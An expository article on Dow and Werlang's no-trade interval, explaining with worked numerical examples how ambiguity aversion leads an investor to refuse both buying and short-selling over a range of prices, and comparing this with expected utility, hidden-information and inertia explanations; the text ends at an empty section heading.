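# Dow and Werlang's no-trade interval: ambiguity aversion as a reason not to trade

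## Why refusing both sides of a bet needs explaining

An investor can bet on an asset by buying it, or bet against it by selling it short, which means selling an asset one does not own and owing its payoff later. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, proved that an investor who dislikes unknown probabilities will do neither over a range of prices, called the no-trade interval. Under the standard theory of choice, there is exactly one price at which the investor does neither.

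The no-trade range describes familiar behavior. Most people hold no position in most assets and would turn down either side of most bets a stranger might offer them. But the standard theory allows surprisingly little of this behavior, and the usual explanation, that people dislike risk, does not account for it.

### One asset and one investor

In expected utility theory, the standard theory, a person assigns a probability to each outcome and a utility to each level of wealth, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. She is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

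In *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) use an example from Mukerji and Tallon in which an asset pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H. For an investor who assigns H a probability of 0.55, the expected payoff is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.1. Her existing wealth is certain, so she has no use for the asset as insurance.

Suppose the price is 2. Each unit an investor buys wins her 1 with probability 0.55 and loses her 1 with probability 0.45, for an expected gain of 0.1. A timid investor may well refuse a whole unit on those terms, but she can also buy a tenth or a hundredth of a unit. The table shows the calculation for an investor with the utility function u(w) = −e^(−w). The cost of the risk is the most she would give up to receive the expected gain for certain.

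| Units bought at a price of 2 | Expected gain | Cost of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.455 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

Cutting the stake to a tenth cuts the expected gain to a tenth, but it cuts the penalty for risk to roughly a hundredth. The gain must therefore outweigh the penalty once the stake is small enough. This investor does best with about a tenth of a unit, and even one who was ten times as risk-averse would still buy about a hundredth.

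If she buys x units at price p, her expected utility is 0.45·u(W + x(1 − p)) + 0.55·u(W + x(3 − p)), where W is her wealth. At x = 0 the slope is u′(W) × (2.1 − p), which is positive when the price is below 2.1 and negative when it is above, however risk-averse she is. Risk aversion enters through the curvature of u, whose effect near zero is proportional to the square of the stake. Epstein and Zin (1990) credit John Pratt with the underlying point that utility is linear to a first approximation for small gambles, and that the premium a person demands for bearing the risk is proportional to the variance.

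So below 2.1 she buys, and above 2.1 the slope is negative and she sells short. At exactly 2.1 any position carries risk for no expected gain, so she stays out. Kenneth Arrow gave this result in "The Theory of Risk Aversion", one of the Helsinki lectures published in 1965 (Yaari, *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty*). The result requires a utility function with no kink at her current wealth. Under that condition, Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, call staying out a knife-edge case, and point out that if the asset is riskier, the investor takes a smaller position but still trades.

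Real bets have more than vanishing stakes, but Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that the stakes would have to be very large for the curve of the utility function to explain why people refuse favorable bets. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at every level of wealth must value the eleventh dollar above her present wealth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth dollar below it. Repeating this step at higher and higher levels of wealth shows that she values a dollar $880 above her present wealth at most 1/2,000 as much. She would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any sum whatever. Hardly anyone is like that, so the curve of the utility function cannot be why people refuse modest bets in their favor.

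The expected payoff is 1 + 2P(H), so an expected-utility investor who will neither buy nor sell short at a price of 2 must think that H has a probability of exactly 0.5. If she also stays out at 2.2, she must think the probability is exactly 0.6. Her belief could happen to match one of these prices but not both, so refusing both sides at two prices contradicts expected-utility theory, however much she dislikes risk.

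### Known odds and unknown odds

Dow and Werlang explain the refusal by dropping the assumption that she has a single probability for H. Frank Knight had already argued in 1921 that some uncertainties come with numerical probabilities and others do not. Economists now speak of risk when people know the probabilities and ambiguity when they do not. Dow and Werlang call ambiguity "uncertainty".

Knight's distinction was hard to make precise because a person's bets often reveal a probability even when no statistics exist. Frank Ramsey linked a belief of 1/3 to a willingness to bet at two to one. Leonard Savage later set out axioms under which a person's choices reveal a probability for every event, so she acts as if all ambiguity were risk. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked for choices that break those axioms but that sensible people make and stand by on reflection.

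His best-known case has two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. The first holds 50 of each color, but you don't know the proportions in the second. You bet on the color of a ball drawn from one urn, winning $100 if you are right and losing nothing if you are wrong. Halevy (1998), in *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information*, describes a common pattern in which people do not care which color they bet on within either urn but, for both red and black, would rather bet on the first urn than the second.

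No single probability q of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies that q is less than 1/2. Preferring it for black implies that 1 − q is less than 1/2, so that q is more than 1/2. The utility of money can't explain the preferences either, because all four bets have the same two prizes and an expected-utility maximizer would compare only the chances of winning. As Ellsberg put it, people who choose this way are not maximizing expected utility on any probabilities. They show ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones.

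Whether they are making a mistake is disputed. Howard Raiffa, by Ellsberg's account, favored the view that people need more drill in following Savage's axioms. Raiffa also let students choose their own color, and Ellsberg conceded that this could change the choices, because a student who tosses a coin to decide between red and black turns a bet on the second urn into an even chance. Epstein and Schneider use the same observation to define ambiguity aversion as a taste for mixing bets so that the unknown proportions cancel out. They defend this taste by arguing that someone with poor information would be irrational to behave as though she had good information, and that investors in financial markets typically do not know the odds. They also report that many laboratory experiments have confirmed Ellsberg's pattern. This evidence may be enough for explaining why people stay out of a market,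 since the explanation requires only that people have the preference, whether or not they should.

### Two people and a common prior

The investor in the example faced a price, and it did not matter who had set it. An actual trade has two parties, and the best-known explanation of why people do not trade starts from what each party can infer about the other.

A prior is the probability distribution a person holds before receiving any private information. People have a common prior if they all start from the same distribution, so that their beliefs differ only because their information does. The usual defense of assuming a common prior is that two people with the same information and training ought to reach the same conclusions, a view Halevy calls the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Halevy also notes the objection that economists let people differ in their tastes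 without asking why, so it is unclear why they should insist that people share a prior.

The account also relies on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Robert Aumann used the notion in 1976 to prove his agreement theorem: if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Suppose the two people are Ann and Bob. If Ann's probability is common knowledge, it must be the same in every situation that the two of them cannot jointly rule out, so it equals the event's average probability over all those situations. The same is true of Bob's probability, and because they have a common prior, the two averages are equal.

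Milgrom and Stokey (1982) applied this reasoning to trade. Their no-trade theorem begins with risk-averse traders who have already traded until no exchange could make one of them better off without making another worse off. Each then receives private information. The traders must agree on how likely each piece of information would be in each state that affects payoffs, a condition called concordant beliefs. This is weaker than a common prior because the traders may still disagree about how likely the states themselves are; their earlier trades already include any bets based on that disagreement. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, nobody strictly gains from it, and strictly risk-averse traders do not trade.

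The intuition is that another person's willingness to bet against you is bad news about the bet. In Milgrom and Stokey's example, two risk-neutral traders each have private information that gives them a 2/3 chance of winning an even-money bet against the other. If each considered only their own information, both would accept. But each can work out when the other would refuse, and so what the other's acceptance implies. Once both have followed this reasoning through, only one case remains in which both would accept, and in that case each has an even chance of winning. If they were even slightly risk-averse, they would not bet.

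A further theorem lets us infer something about people's beliefs from the bets they would accept. A bet is agreeable if the payments sum to zero and every participant, whatever she may have learned, expects to gain. Hellman and Pintér, in *Charges and Bets*, describe the classical result that people can find an agreeable bet if and only if their beliefs could not have come from a common prior. Having a common prior in this sense depends only on present beliefs. Two people who started from different priors still count as having a common one if some single prior would account for what they believe now. The equivalence holds when the set of possible states is finite, and more generally when it is compact. In some cases with infinitely many states, there is neither an ordinary common prior nor an agreeable bet, and Hellman and Pintér recover the equivalence only by admitting a broader kind of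 probability. The theorem also makes the more basic assumption that each participant judges a bet by its expected value under one probability distribution, which is not how people who choose like Ellsberg's subjects judge bets.

Economists mostly treat these theorems as a puzzle about why there is so much trade. Halevy observes that much actual trade seems to come from differences in information. Milgrom and Stokey's conditions rule out such trade, so one of the conditions must fail. Perhaps the traders had not exhausted their gains from trade beforehand, or each slightly doubts that the others are rational. Their priors may also differ, although Halevy cites work by Stephen Morris showing that not every difference in priors is enough to produce trade.

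### Three questions under one name

"No trade" can thus refer to quite different things, and the asset that pays 1 or 3 is enough to tell them apart.

Our investor will neither buy nor sell short at a price of 2, and she also refuses both trades at 2.2. Her refusal does not depend on any belief about who is offering the price or why. Expected utility theory cannot explain why she refuses both sides, however risk-averse we assume she is.

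Another question is why private information does not create trade. Suppose two people have already made every exchange they wanted, and then each receives a confidential report about whether H will occur. Their probabilities for H now differ, which should give them a reason to trade, but they still do not. In Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, each trader declines because of what she infers from the other's willingness to trade.

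Another question is why people with different beliefs do not bet. Suppose one person gives H a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.6, neither has private information, and each knows the other's probability. At a price of 2.1, the first expects to make 0.1 on each unit sold short, and the second expects to make 0.1 on each unit bought. If both maximize expected utility and face no other risk to their wealth, they should bet at least a little. If they do not, the reason may be something other than agreement.

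Dow and Werlang's theorem answers the question about the single investor. There is no second trader in it, and no private information.

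## Dow and Werlang's result: a range of prices instead of one

In Dow and Werlang's model, the asset still pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H, but the weights the investor gives the two states need not add up to one. She is otherwise a standard investor. Her wealth is certain, she is risk-averse or indifferent to risk, and she can buy the asset or sell it short at the going price.

Suppose she gives L a weight of 0.3 and H a weight of 0.4, as in Mukerji and Tallon's version of the example. The weights sum to 0.7, and the missing 0.3 reflects ambiguity because she lacks the evidence to assign it to either state.

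Weights of this kind form a capacity, a function v that assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never less weight to an event than to a part of it. Ordinary probabilities are capacities for which the weights of two mutually exclusive events add up to the weight of the event that either occurs. To represent ambiguity aversion, Dow and Werlang assume that v is convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for any two events A and B. With two states, this is equivalent to v(L) + v(H) ≤ 1.

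Multiplying each payoff by its weight no longer gives a sensible value. An asset that paid 1 in both states would come out at 0.7, although its owner is sure to get 1. The Choquet integral, written I(X) for an asset X, avoids this by starting from the lowest payoff and adding each further step, multiplied by the weight on getting at least that much. For payoffs x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ,

I(X) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·v(X ≥ x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·v(X ≥ xₙ).

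The asset in the example pays at least 1, and 2 more in state H, so I(X) = 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. A short seller owes the payoff, so she loses 3 at worst and 2 less in state L, which gives I(−X) = −3 + 2 × 0.3 = −2.4. If the weights added up to one, the two calculations would give the same number with opposite signs.

### The theorem and its proof

In Schmeidler's theory of Choquet expected utility, a person values an option by applying this integral to her utilities. Dow and Werlang proved that such an investor buys some of the asset if its price is below I(X), sells some short if the price is above −I(−X), and holds none in between. In the example, she buys below 1.8 and sells short above 2.4, so she makes neither trade at 2 or 2.2.

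The proof compares two slopes. If she buys x units at price p, her wealth becomes W + x(X − p). For a small x, her utility in each state changes by about u′(W)·x·(X − p), and the integral lets us take a positive constant such as u′(W)·x outside. The value of buying therefore starts to change at the rate

u′(W)(I(X) − p).

If she sells x units short, her wealth becomes W + x(p − X), and the same steps give

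u′(W)(p + I(−X)).

At a price of 2, these rates are −0.2 and −0.4 times u′(W), so she loses by trading in either direction. Under expected utility the two rates are equal and opposite, so at every price but one, one of them is positive. The rates apply only to small trades, but when u is concave, each further unit is worth no more to her than the one before, so a large position is unattractive if a small one on the same side is.

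The limits of the range are also the lowest and highest expected payoffs over the core of v, the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the weight v gives it. Here H must have a probability of at least 0.4 and L at least 0.3, so P(H) can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The expected payoff, 1 + 2P(H), then runs from 1.8 to 2.4. Schmeidler proved that for a convex capacity the Choquet integral is the lowest expected value over the core. The investor buys when the price is below every expected payoff she considers possible, and sells short when it is above all of them.

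She has the same set of probabilities in mind whether she considers buying or selling short, even though she uses 0.4 as the probability of H for buying and 0.7 for selling short. Billot, Mukerji and Tallon (2019) explain in *Market Allocations under Ambiguity* that the states that are bad for a short seller are good for a buyer, so each trade has its own worst case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility starts directly from a set of priors, and the investor values each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the set contains every probability of H from 0.4 to 0.7, the investor has the same no-trade interval. Critics object that always assuming the worst is paranoid. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set need not contain every logically possible prior. Someone who knows nothing about the mix of colors in an urn may still consider only probabilities between 1/3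 and 2/3, so the worst case is fairly mild.

### Why a smaller stake does not help

An investor who is sure that H has a probability of 0.55, the middle of the range from 0.4 to 0.7, expects to gain 0.1 on each unit she buys at 2. If she is instead unsure where in that range the probability lies, the payoff she counts on falls from 2.1 to 1.8, an ambiguity penalty of 0.3 per unit. If she buys a tenth of a unit, the gain falls to 0.01 and the penalty to 0.03. Unlike the penalty for risk, the penalty for ambiguity shrinks only in proportion to the stake, so it exceeds the gain at every size.

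Economists call this a first-order effect. A graph of the investor's welfare against her position has a kink at zero and slopes down on both sides.

Epstein and Schneider's model of a stock investor makes the contrast with risk clear. The investor has an estimate of how much the stock will outperform a safe asset, and a margin by which that estimate could be wrong. If the estimate exceeds the margin, the share of her wealth she puts into the stock is approximately the estimate minus the margin, divided by the variance of the return. If the estimate is 4 percent and the standard deviation is 20 percent, she invests all her wealth in the stock when the margin is zero, a quarter when it is 3 points, and nothing when it is 5 points. By contrast, doubling the variance would only halve her holding.

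### How wide the range is

For the asset paying 1 or 3, the lower limit is 1 + 2v(H) and the upper limit is 3 − 2v(L). The width of the range is therefore 2 × (1 − v(L) − v(H)), which is the gap between the two payoffs times the unassigned weight. Every capacity in the table gives a range centered on 2.1, but each leaves more weight unassigned than the one before.

| v(L) | v(H) | Buys below | Sells short above | Width |
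|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

When the weights add up to one, the range shrinks to the single price of expected utility theory. An investor who gave both states a weight of zero would refuse to trade at any price between 1 and 3. In *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, the working paper behind their article, Dow and Werlang (1988) define an increase in ambiguity aversion and prove in general that it widens the range.

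Some models derive the range from something closer to a statistical estimate than a capacity, whose numbers may look arbitrary. In *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity*, Anthropelos and Schneider (2022) start from one reference distribution and let the investor consider all distributions within a certain distance of it. Her welfare equals her expected utility under the reference distribution minus a multiple of the standard deviation of her utility. The range is the expected payoff plus or minus the same multiple of the payoff's standard deviation. If the reference probability of H is 0.55, the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so a multiple of 0.3 again gives a range from about 1.8 to 2.4. Anthropelos and Schneider compare the range to a bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell.

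### The weakest assumptions that work

Dow and Werlang showed that a convex capacity and a concave utility function are enough to produce the range. Chateauneuf and Ventura showed that, for an investor with Choquet expected utility and a smooth, increasing utility function, the range exists for every asset if and only if utility is concave and the capacity v satisfies v(A) + v(not A) ≤ 1 for every event A.

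To see why the weights must satisfy this condition, consider an asset that pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. The investor buys it below v(A) and sells it short above 1 − v(not A). If the two weights summed to more than one, the selling limit would be below the buying limit, and she would find both trades attractive at prices between them. Anthropelos and Schneider find this behavior in investors who like ambiguity, who never prefer a zero position and are willing to trade in either direction at intermediate prices. Utility must also be concave, because an investor who enjoyed risk might turn down a small stake at a price inside the range but accept a large one.

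With two states, the condition on the weights is the same as convexity, but with three it is weaker. For example, if each of three states has a weight of 0.3 and each pair has a weight of 0.5, the weights on an event and its complement sum to 0.8, so the range exists. But the capacity is not convex, because a pair weighs less than its two members together. An investor with these weights buys a bet on a pair below 0.5 and sells it short above 0.7. Every distribution in the core gives the pair a probability of at least 0.6, so her lower limit is not the lowest expected payoff over the core. The range can therefore exist even when worst-case probabilities do not explain it.

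Chateauneuf and Ventura also state the condition in terms of preferences. If a mixture of two positions yields a guaranteed amount, the investor must like that amount at least as much as the less attractive of the two positions. Buying an asset and selling it short cancel out, so she can't prefer both of them to doing nothing. This mild requirement resembles the taste for mixing bets in Ellsberg's example.

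Their version covers negative payoffs too, which extends the result to insurance. If a fire would cost a homeowner 100, and an insurer gives "no fire" a weight of 0.7, the insurer will want a premium of more than 30, even if he gives "fire" a weight of only 0.1.

### Investors who already bear uncertainty

Now suppose the investor's wealth is uncertain because she owns a business that earns 3 in state L and 1 in state H. Buying one unit of the asset would make her total wealth the same in both states. Until she holds a full unit, H is her bad state, so she uses a probability of 0.7 for it and values the asset at 2.4. Beyond one unit, L becomes her bad state, and she values further units at 1.8. If she is risk-neutral, she buys exactly one unit at every price between 1.8 and 2.4. With certain wealth, she would have bought nothing at those prices.

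Her holding is still insensitive to the price, but it is now the amount that fully insures her. If she holds none of the asset, 2.4 is the only price at which she would choose not to trade. Billot and colleagues also conclude that an ambiguity-averse investor whose other assets depend on the same states will use a new asset as a hedge.

The original result can still hold when her wealth is uncertain. Epstein and Schneider consider an investor who holds bonds with an uncertain real return and can also buy stocks, which tend to do well when bonds do badly. She knows the probabilities of the bond returns, and only the average return on stocks is ambiguous. Because stocks hedge her bonds, it takes more ambiguity to stop her from buying them, but there is still a range of expected returns at which she holds none. Epstein and Schneider trace the belief that inertia requires certain wealth to examples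 with only two states, where any uncertainty in her wealth must involve the ambiguous states. More generally, the result depends on whether she is already exposed to the ambiguity in the asset.

### From one investor to a market

People may still trade even if everyone in the market is ambiguity-averse. If the harvest may fail, somebody has to bear the loss, and no set of trades can make everyone's wealth certain. An investor who starts out owning an ambiguous asset must also sell it to reach a position of zero.

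Billot and colleagues report a 2000 result by Chateauneuf, Dana and Tallon for an economy in which everyone has the same convex capacity. If total wealth differs from state to state, the economy reaches the same allocations as one in which everyone maximizes expected utility using the distribution in the core that gives total wealth its lowest expected value. When people share risks efficiently, they all grow richer or poorer together, so they have the same bad states and therefore the same worst-case distribution. If total wealth were 4 in L and 8 in H, people who gave L a weight of 0.3 and H a weight of 0.4 would all act as if H had a probability of 0.4, and would trade just as much as expected-utility maximizers with that belief.

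This seriously limits what the no-trade interval can explain. To explain why people don't trade, economists have had to add assumptions about what people own and what the assets pay. In Mukerji and Tallon's 2001 model, people could share their risks by trading assets, but each asset's payoff also depends on something ambiguous that is unrelated to anyone's other wealth. If people are averse enough to this ambiguity, they keep their risks instead of trading. Holding many such assets doesn't solve the problem, because the ambiguity doesn't average out as risk would. Chateauneuf and de Castro proved in 2011 that greater ambiguity aversion reduces the scope for mutually beneficial trade if people's initial holdings are unambiguous.

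A market with few participants does not necessarily have little trade. In Easley and O'Hara's 2009 model, ambiguity-averse investors hold none of the risky asset, and more sophisticated investors hold all of it. But the ambiguity-averse investors still trade whenever they need to exit a position.

### Investors who choose before seeing the price

The investor in the theorem sees the price and then decides. Real investors can also place limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell depending on what the price turns out to be. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) show in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* that this difference matters a great deal.

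Suppose the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 3 and carries no information about the payoff. An investor following the theorem might plan to buy one unit below 1.8, sell one short above 2.4, and do nothing in between. She could instead plan to buy one unit whenever the price is below 2.1 and sell one short whenever it is above. This second plan adds purchases at an average price of 1.95 and equally likely short sales at an average price of 2.25. The asset's payoff cancels out on average across these added trades, leaving a gain from the difference in price. A risk-neutral investor does better with the second plan in both state L and state H, so she should prefer it however little she knows about their probabilities.

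The unpredictable price plays the same role as the coin in Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg. In the *International Economic Review* in February 2026, Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version that allows for risk aversion, for prices that carry information, and for ambiguity about how prices relate to payoffs. They show that for any limit order an ambiguity-averse investor chooses, an expected-utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk and some suitable belief could have chosen the same order.

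Under their result, an investor may still place no orders at all. But an expected-utility maximizer would also place none if she believed that the price always equaled the expected payoff, so an observer could not tell from an investor's inaction that she was averse to ambiguity.

If the price turns out to be 2, her order under the better plan commits her to buy, but if she reconsiders the purchase then, its worst-case expected payoff is only 1.8 and she wants to cancel. The plan helps her only if she can bind herself to it, or if she sticks to plans because they were best when she made them. Dow and Werlang's result therefore fits a person who receives an unexpected offer at a stated price better than it fits an investor who regularly leaves standing orders with a broker.

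### Ambiguity aversion without a kink

Some theories of ambiguity aversion don't produce a range of prices. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, a person has a set of possible probabilities and a view about how likely each of them is to be correct. She calculates her expected utility under each one, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the resulting values, weighted by those likelihoods. If φ is concave, she dislikes having her expected utility depend on which probability is correct, and she makes the choices in Ellsberg's example.

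Suppose a risk-neutral investor thinks the probability of H is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7. At a price of 2, her expected gain per unit is −0.2 or 0.4, which averages 0.1. Because φ has no kink, it is nearly a straight line over small amounts, so a small enough purchase is worth making. This is the same argument that applied to risk, now applied to uncertainty about the probability of H. With φ(y) = −e^(−ay), where a larger a means more ambiguity aversion, she buys about 1.16/a units, which is about 0.12 of a unit if a is 10 and 0.012 if a is 100. She takes no position only at a price of 2.1, where the average expected gain is zero.

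As φ becomes more curved, her behavior approaches that of a maxmin investor who considers both probabilities, and her purchase shrinks toward zero. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish a tiny position from none. At a = 100 and a price of 2, her best trade is worth only about 0.0006, so almost any fee would keep her from trading. But the fee would then partly explain why she doesn't trade, whereas Dow and Werlang's investor doesn't trade even when there is no fee.

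The two theories also give different values for a simpler gamble. Suppose a bet on an urn with unknown proportions is worth $40 to you, and someone offers you a coin toss that gives you either that bet or $40 in cash. Under maxmin expected utility, if you are risk-neutral, the coin toss is also worth $40. In the smooth model it is worth more, because the chance of cash reduces your exposure to the unknown proportions. Epstein and Schneider consider $40 the reasonable answer, because tossing a coin for the bet gives you no more confidence about what is in the urn.

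## Other explanations of the same range, and the evidence

Dow and Werlang's investor faces only a price, but a real bet is usually offered by another person. If you don't know the true probability of an event, that person may know more about it than you do. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that this is enough to explain why people refuse both sides of a bet. Morris quotes a textbook example in which you announce to a room full of meteorologists that the chance of rain is 95 percent, and they all rush at you waving money. You would probably change your mind about the rain, even if you weren't averse to ambiguity.

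### When the other side may know more

In Morris's model, two people consider a bet on whether a Republican will win a presidential election. The buyer would pay a price p for a contract worth $1 if the Republican wins, and the seller would take the other side. They start from different priors, and each knows the other's. The calculations are easiest in odds, meaning the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss.

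Each person then sees a private signal s between 0 and 1. Its density is 2s if the Republican will win and 2(1 − s) if not, so a signal of s multiplies a person's odds of a Republican win by s/(1 − s). Both people decide at the same time whether to accept the bet, and it goes ahead only if both accept.

Suppose the buyer accepts if her signal is at least b, and the seller accepts if his is at most a. If the seller accepts, the buyer can infer that his signal was a or lower, which multiplies her odds by a/(2 − a). The seller can likewise infer that her signal was b or higher, which multiplies his odds by (1 + b)/(1 − b). At the cutoffs both are just willing to bet, so for betting odds P = p/(1 − p),

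buyer's prior odds × b/(1 − b) × a/(2 − a) = P

seller's prior odds × a/(1 − a) × (1 + b)/(1 − b) = P.

Dividing the first line by the second gives

buyer's prior odds ÷ seller's prior odds = (1 + b)/b × (2 − a)/(1 − a).

Both terms on the right are greater than 2 whenever the cutoffs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the two people can bet only if the buyer's prior odds are more than four times the seller's. If the buyer starts at 60 percent and the seller at 40 percent, the ratio is only 2.25, and they won't bet at any price. With a common prior the ratio is 1, so they don't bet, which agrees with Milgrom and Stokey's theorem.

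If they start at 75 and 25 percent, the ratio is 9 and they sometimes bet. At a price of 50 cents, the buyer accepts if her signal is 1/2 or more, and the seller accepts if his is 1/2 or less. A buyer whose signal is exactly 1/2 has learned nothing from it, so on her own evidence the contract is still worth 75 cents. But she will pay this seller no more than 50 cents and would not sell him the contract at any price, even though she maximizes expected utility throughout.

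But hidden information does not always produce a single unbroken range. Morris's second example has two signals, good and bad, and each is right two times in three. The buyer's prior is 5/6 and the seller's is 1/2. The table shows what a buyer with a bad signal does as the price falls.

| Price of the $1 contract | Buyer with a bad signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5/7 | Refuses | Her own probability is only 5/7 |
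| 2/3 to 5/7 | Accepts | The seller accepts whatever his signal, so she learns nothing from him |
| 5/9 to 2/3 | Refuses | The seller now accepts only with a bad signal, which lowers her probability to 5/9 |
| Below 5/9 | Accepts | The price is low enough even after two bad signals |

A slightly better price can therefore make her stop buying. Morris shows that, for any finite set of signals, some pair of priors will break up the range in this way. To guarantee an unbroken range, he needs continuous signals whose meaning changes smoothly enough from one to the next. Dow and Werlang's range never breaks up this way because their investor infers nothing from the price.

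Morris also calls ambiguity aversion "especially redundant" as an explanation of asset prices, because trading financial assets is close to a zero-sum game and private information is common. This objection is strong in markets where people know that insiders trade. It is weaker when the uncertainty is about nature and nobody gains from the decision maker's ignorance. Even then, Morris notes, an entrepreneur with a new idea might wonder why nobody else has tried it.

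Ellsberg's urns are harder for Morris to explain. Someone who offers to sell you a bet on red from the unknown urn might well know that it holds few red balls. But Ellsberg's subjects could choose freely among bets on both colors from both urns, so they could infer nothing from the offer, and many still avoided the unknown urn. Morris accepts this and suggests that they were following a rule of thumb. In his account, it is wise in daily life to be wary when someone asks for odds at which you would bet either way, and people carry the habit over to cases where it doesn't apply.

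This reply is a large concession, because a person who follows the rule even when no one could be exploiting her behaves just as Dow and Werlang's investor does, wherever the habit came from. Morris also proposes a way to tell the explanations apart. If hidden information could explain each of a person's refusals separately, but explaining them all would mean assuming that she thinks others have different information each time, then she is averse to ambiguity.

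### When the odds are known

A person may also refuse both sides of a small bet whose odds she knows exactly. In rank-dependent utility, a theory John Quiggin proposed in 1982, a person knows the probabilities but gives extra weight to the worse payoffs. Suppose she knows that H has a probability of 0.55, and she weights the better payoff by its probability raised to the power 1.5. When she considers buying the asset that pays 1 or 3, H is the better state and its weight is about 0.41. When she considers selling it short, L is the better state and its weight is about 0.30. These are almost exactly the weights that gave Dow and Werlang's investor a range from 1.8 to 2.4.

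First-order risk aversion, in which the penalty for risk shrinks only in proportion to the stake, can also produce a range of prices at which an investor doesn't trade. Such a range therefore doesn't by itself show that the investor perceives ambiguity. Modeling the behavior with Choquet expected utility doesn't show it either, because a capacity may be just a distorted probability.

Mukerji and Tallon (2003), in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, distinguish the two explanations by comparing how a person trades two assets that pay the same two amounts. One asset depends on a balanced spinner whose sectors she can see, and the other on a real event, such as whether a president wins a second term. If she has a no-trade range for the real event but a single switching price for the spinner, and that price lies inside the range, she must regard the event as ambiguous.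 The same holds if she has a range for both and the spinner's lies strictly inside the event's.

Suppose her range is 2.0 to 2.2 for the spinner and 1.8 to 2.4 for the real event. At 1.9 she buys only the spinner asset, and at 2.3 she sells only the spinner asset short. She prefers the spinner both when buying and when selling short, as Ellsberg's subjects preferred the known urn for both colors. No single probability, however she distorts it, can explain this. Because the two comparisons are at different prices, the proof also assumes that adding the same sure amount to two small bets does not reverse her preference between them.

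The test doesn't depend on a particular formula for her preferences, and the observer doesn't need to know what the payoffs are worth to her. Mukerji and Tallon remark that the prize could be a banana. But the observer does need to choose the spinner's sectors so that its range or switching price falls in the right place.

Mukerji and Tallon also claimed that anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices must have a no-trade interval for bets on the unknown urn. *Comment on Ellsberg's two-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity* (Higashi, Mukerji and colleagues, 2008) gives a counterexample, a person with smooth ambiguity preferences who satisfies all the original assumptions and makes Ellsberg's choices at every stake but has no such interval.

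To repair the result, they added three assumptions, the most important of which they call Persistence. Suppose a person prefers a bet to win or lose $10 on the known urn to the same bet on the unknown urn plus a certain $1. Persistence requires that, for some such pair of bets, she still prefers the known urn however small the amounts become, when all of them, including the extra dollar, shrink in the same proportion. A maxmin investor who thinks the chance of winning on the unknown urn could be as low as 1/3 keeps this preference, because she values that bet plus the extra dollar at a loss of about $2.33, which shrinks in proportion to the stakes. A person with smooth preferences who thinks the two colors equally likely on average eventually switches to the unknown urn, since at tiny stakes she cares only about the average.

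Higashi and colleagues call their counterexample a knife-edge case. If the person's average belief favored red even slightly, she would rather bet on red from the unknown urn when the stakes were small enough, so she would no longer make Ellsberg's choices at every stake. But an even split is the natural belief about an urn one knows nothing about, so the case is hard to dismiss. The two-asset test still stands because the error affects only the inference from Ellsberg's choices to a no-trade interval. An experiment showing that people avoid an unknown urn therefore doesn't establish that they have such an interval.

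### Staying with the status quo

Truman Bewley rejected the hidden-information explanation of why people do not bet. Morris reports that Bewley found it hard to reconcile with the fact that "people usually seem very fond of their own decisions". In 1986 Bewley proposed instead that people often cannot rank their options.

Bewley's investor has a set of probabilities in mind, like a maxmin investor, but she ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. When she cannot rank a change against what she has, she does not make it. If her wealth is certain and P(H) can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, she has the same no-trade interval as Dow and Werlang's investor.

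The theories make different predictions once the investor's wealth is uncertain. The risk-neutral business owner discussed earlier can insure herself fully by buying one unit of the asset. At a price of 2, she buys it if she is a maxmin investor. If she is Bewley's investor, the purchase changes her expected wealth by anything from −0.2 to 0.4, depending on the probability, so she cannot rank it above doing nothing and remains uninsured. If she had started with the unit, she would have kept it.

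Under ambiguity aversion of Dow and Werlang's kind, people move toward holdings whose payoff is certain, whereas under Bewley's inertia they keep the holdings they start with. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs to test whether people who start with different holdings end up with the same ones.

### Choices in the laboratory

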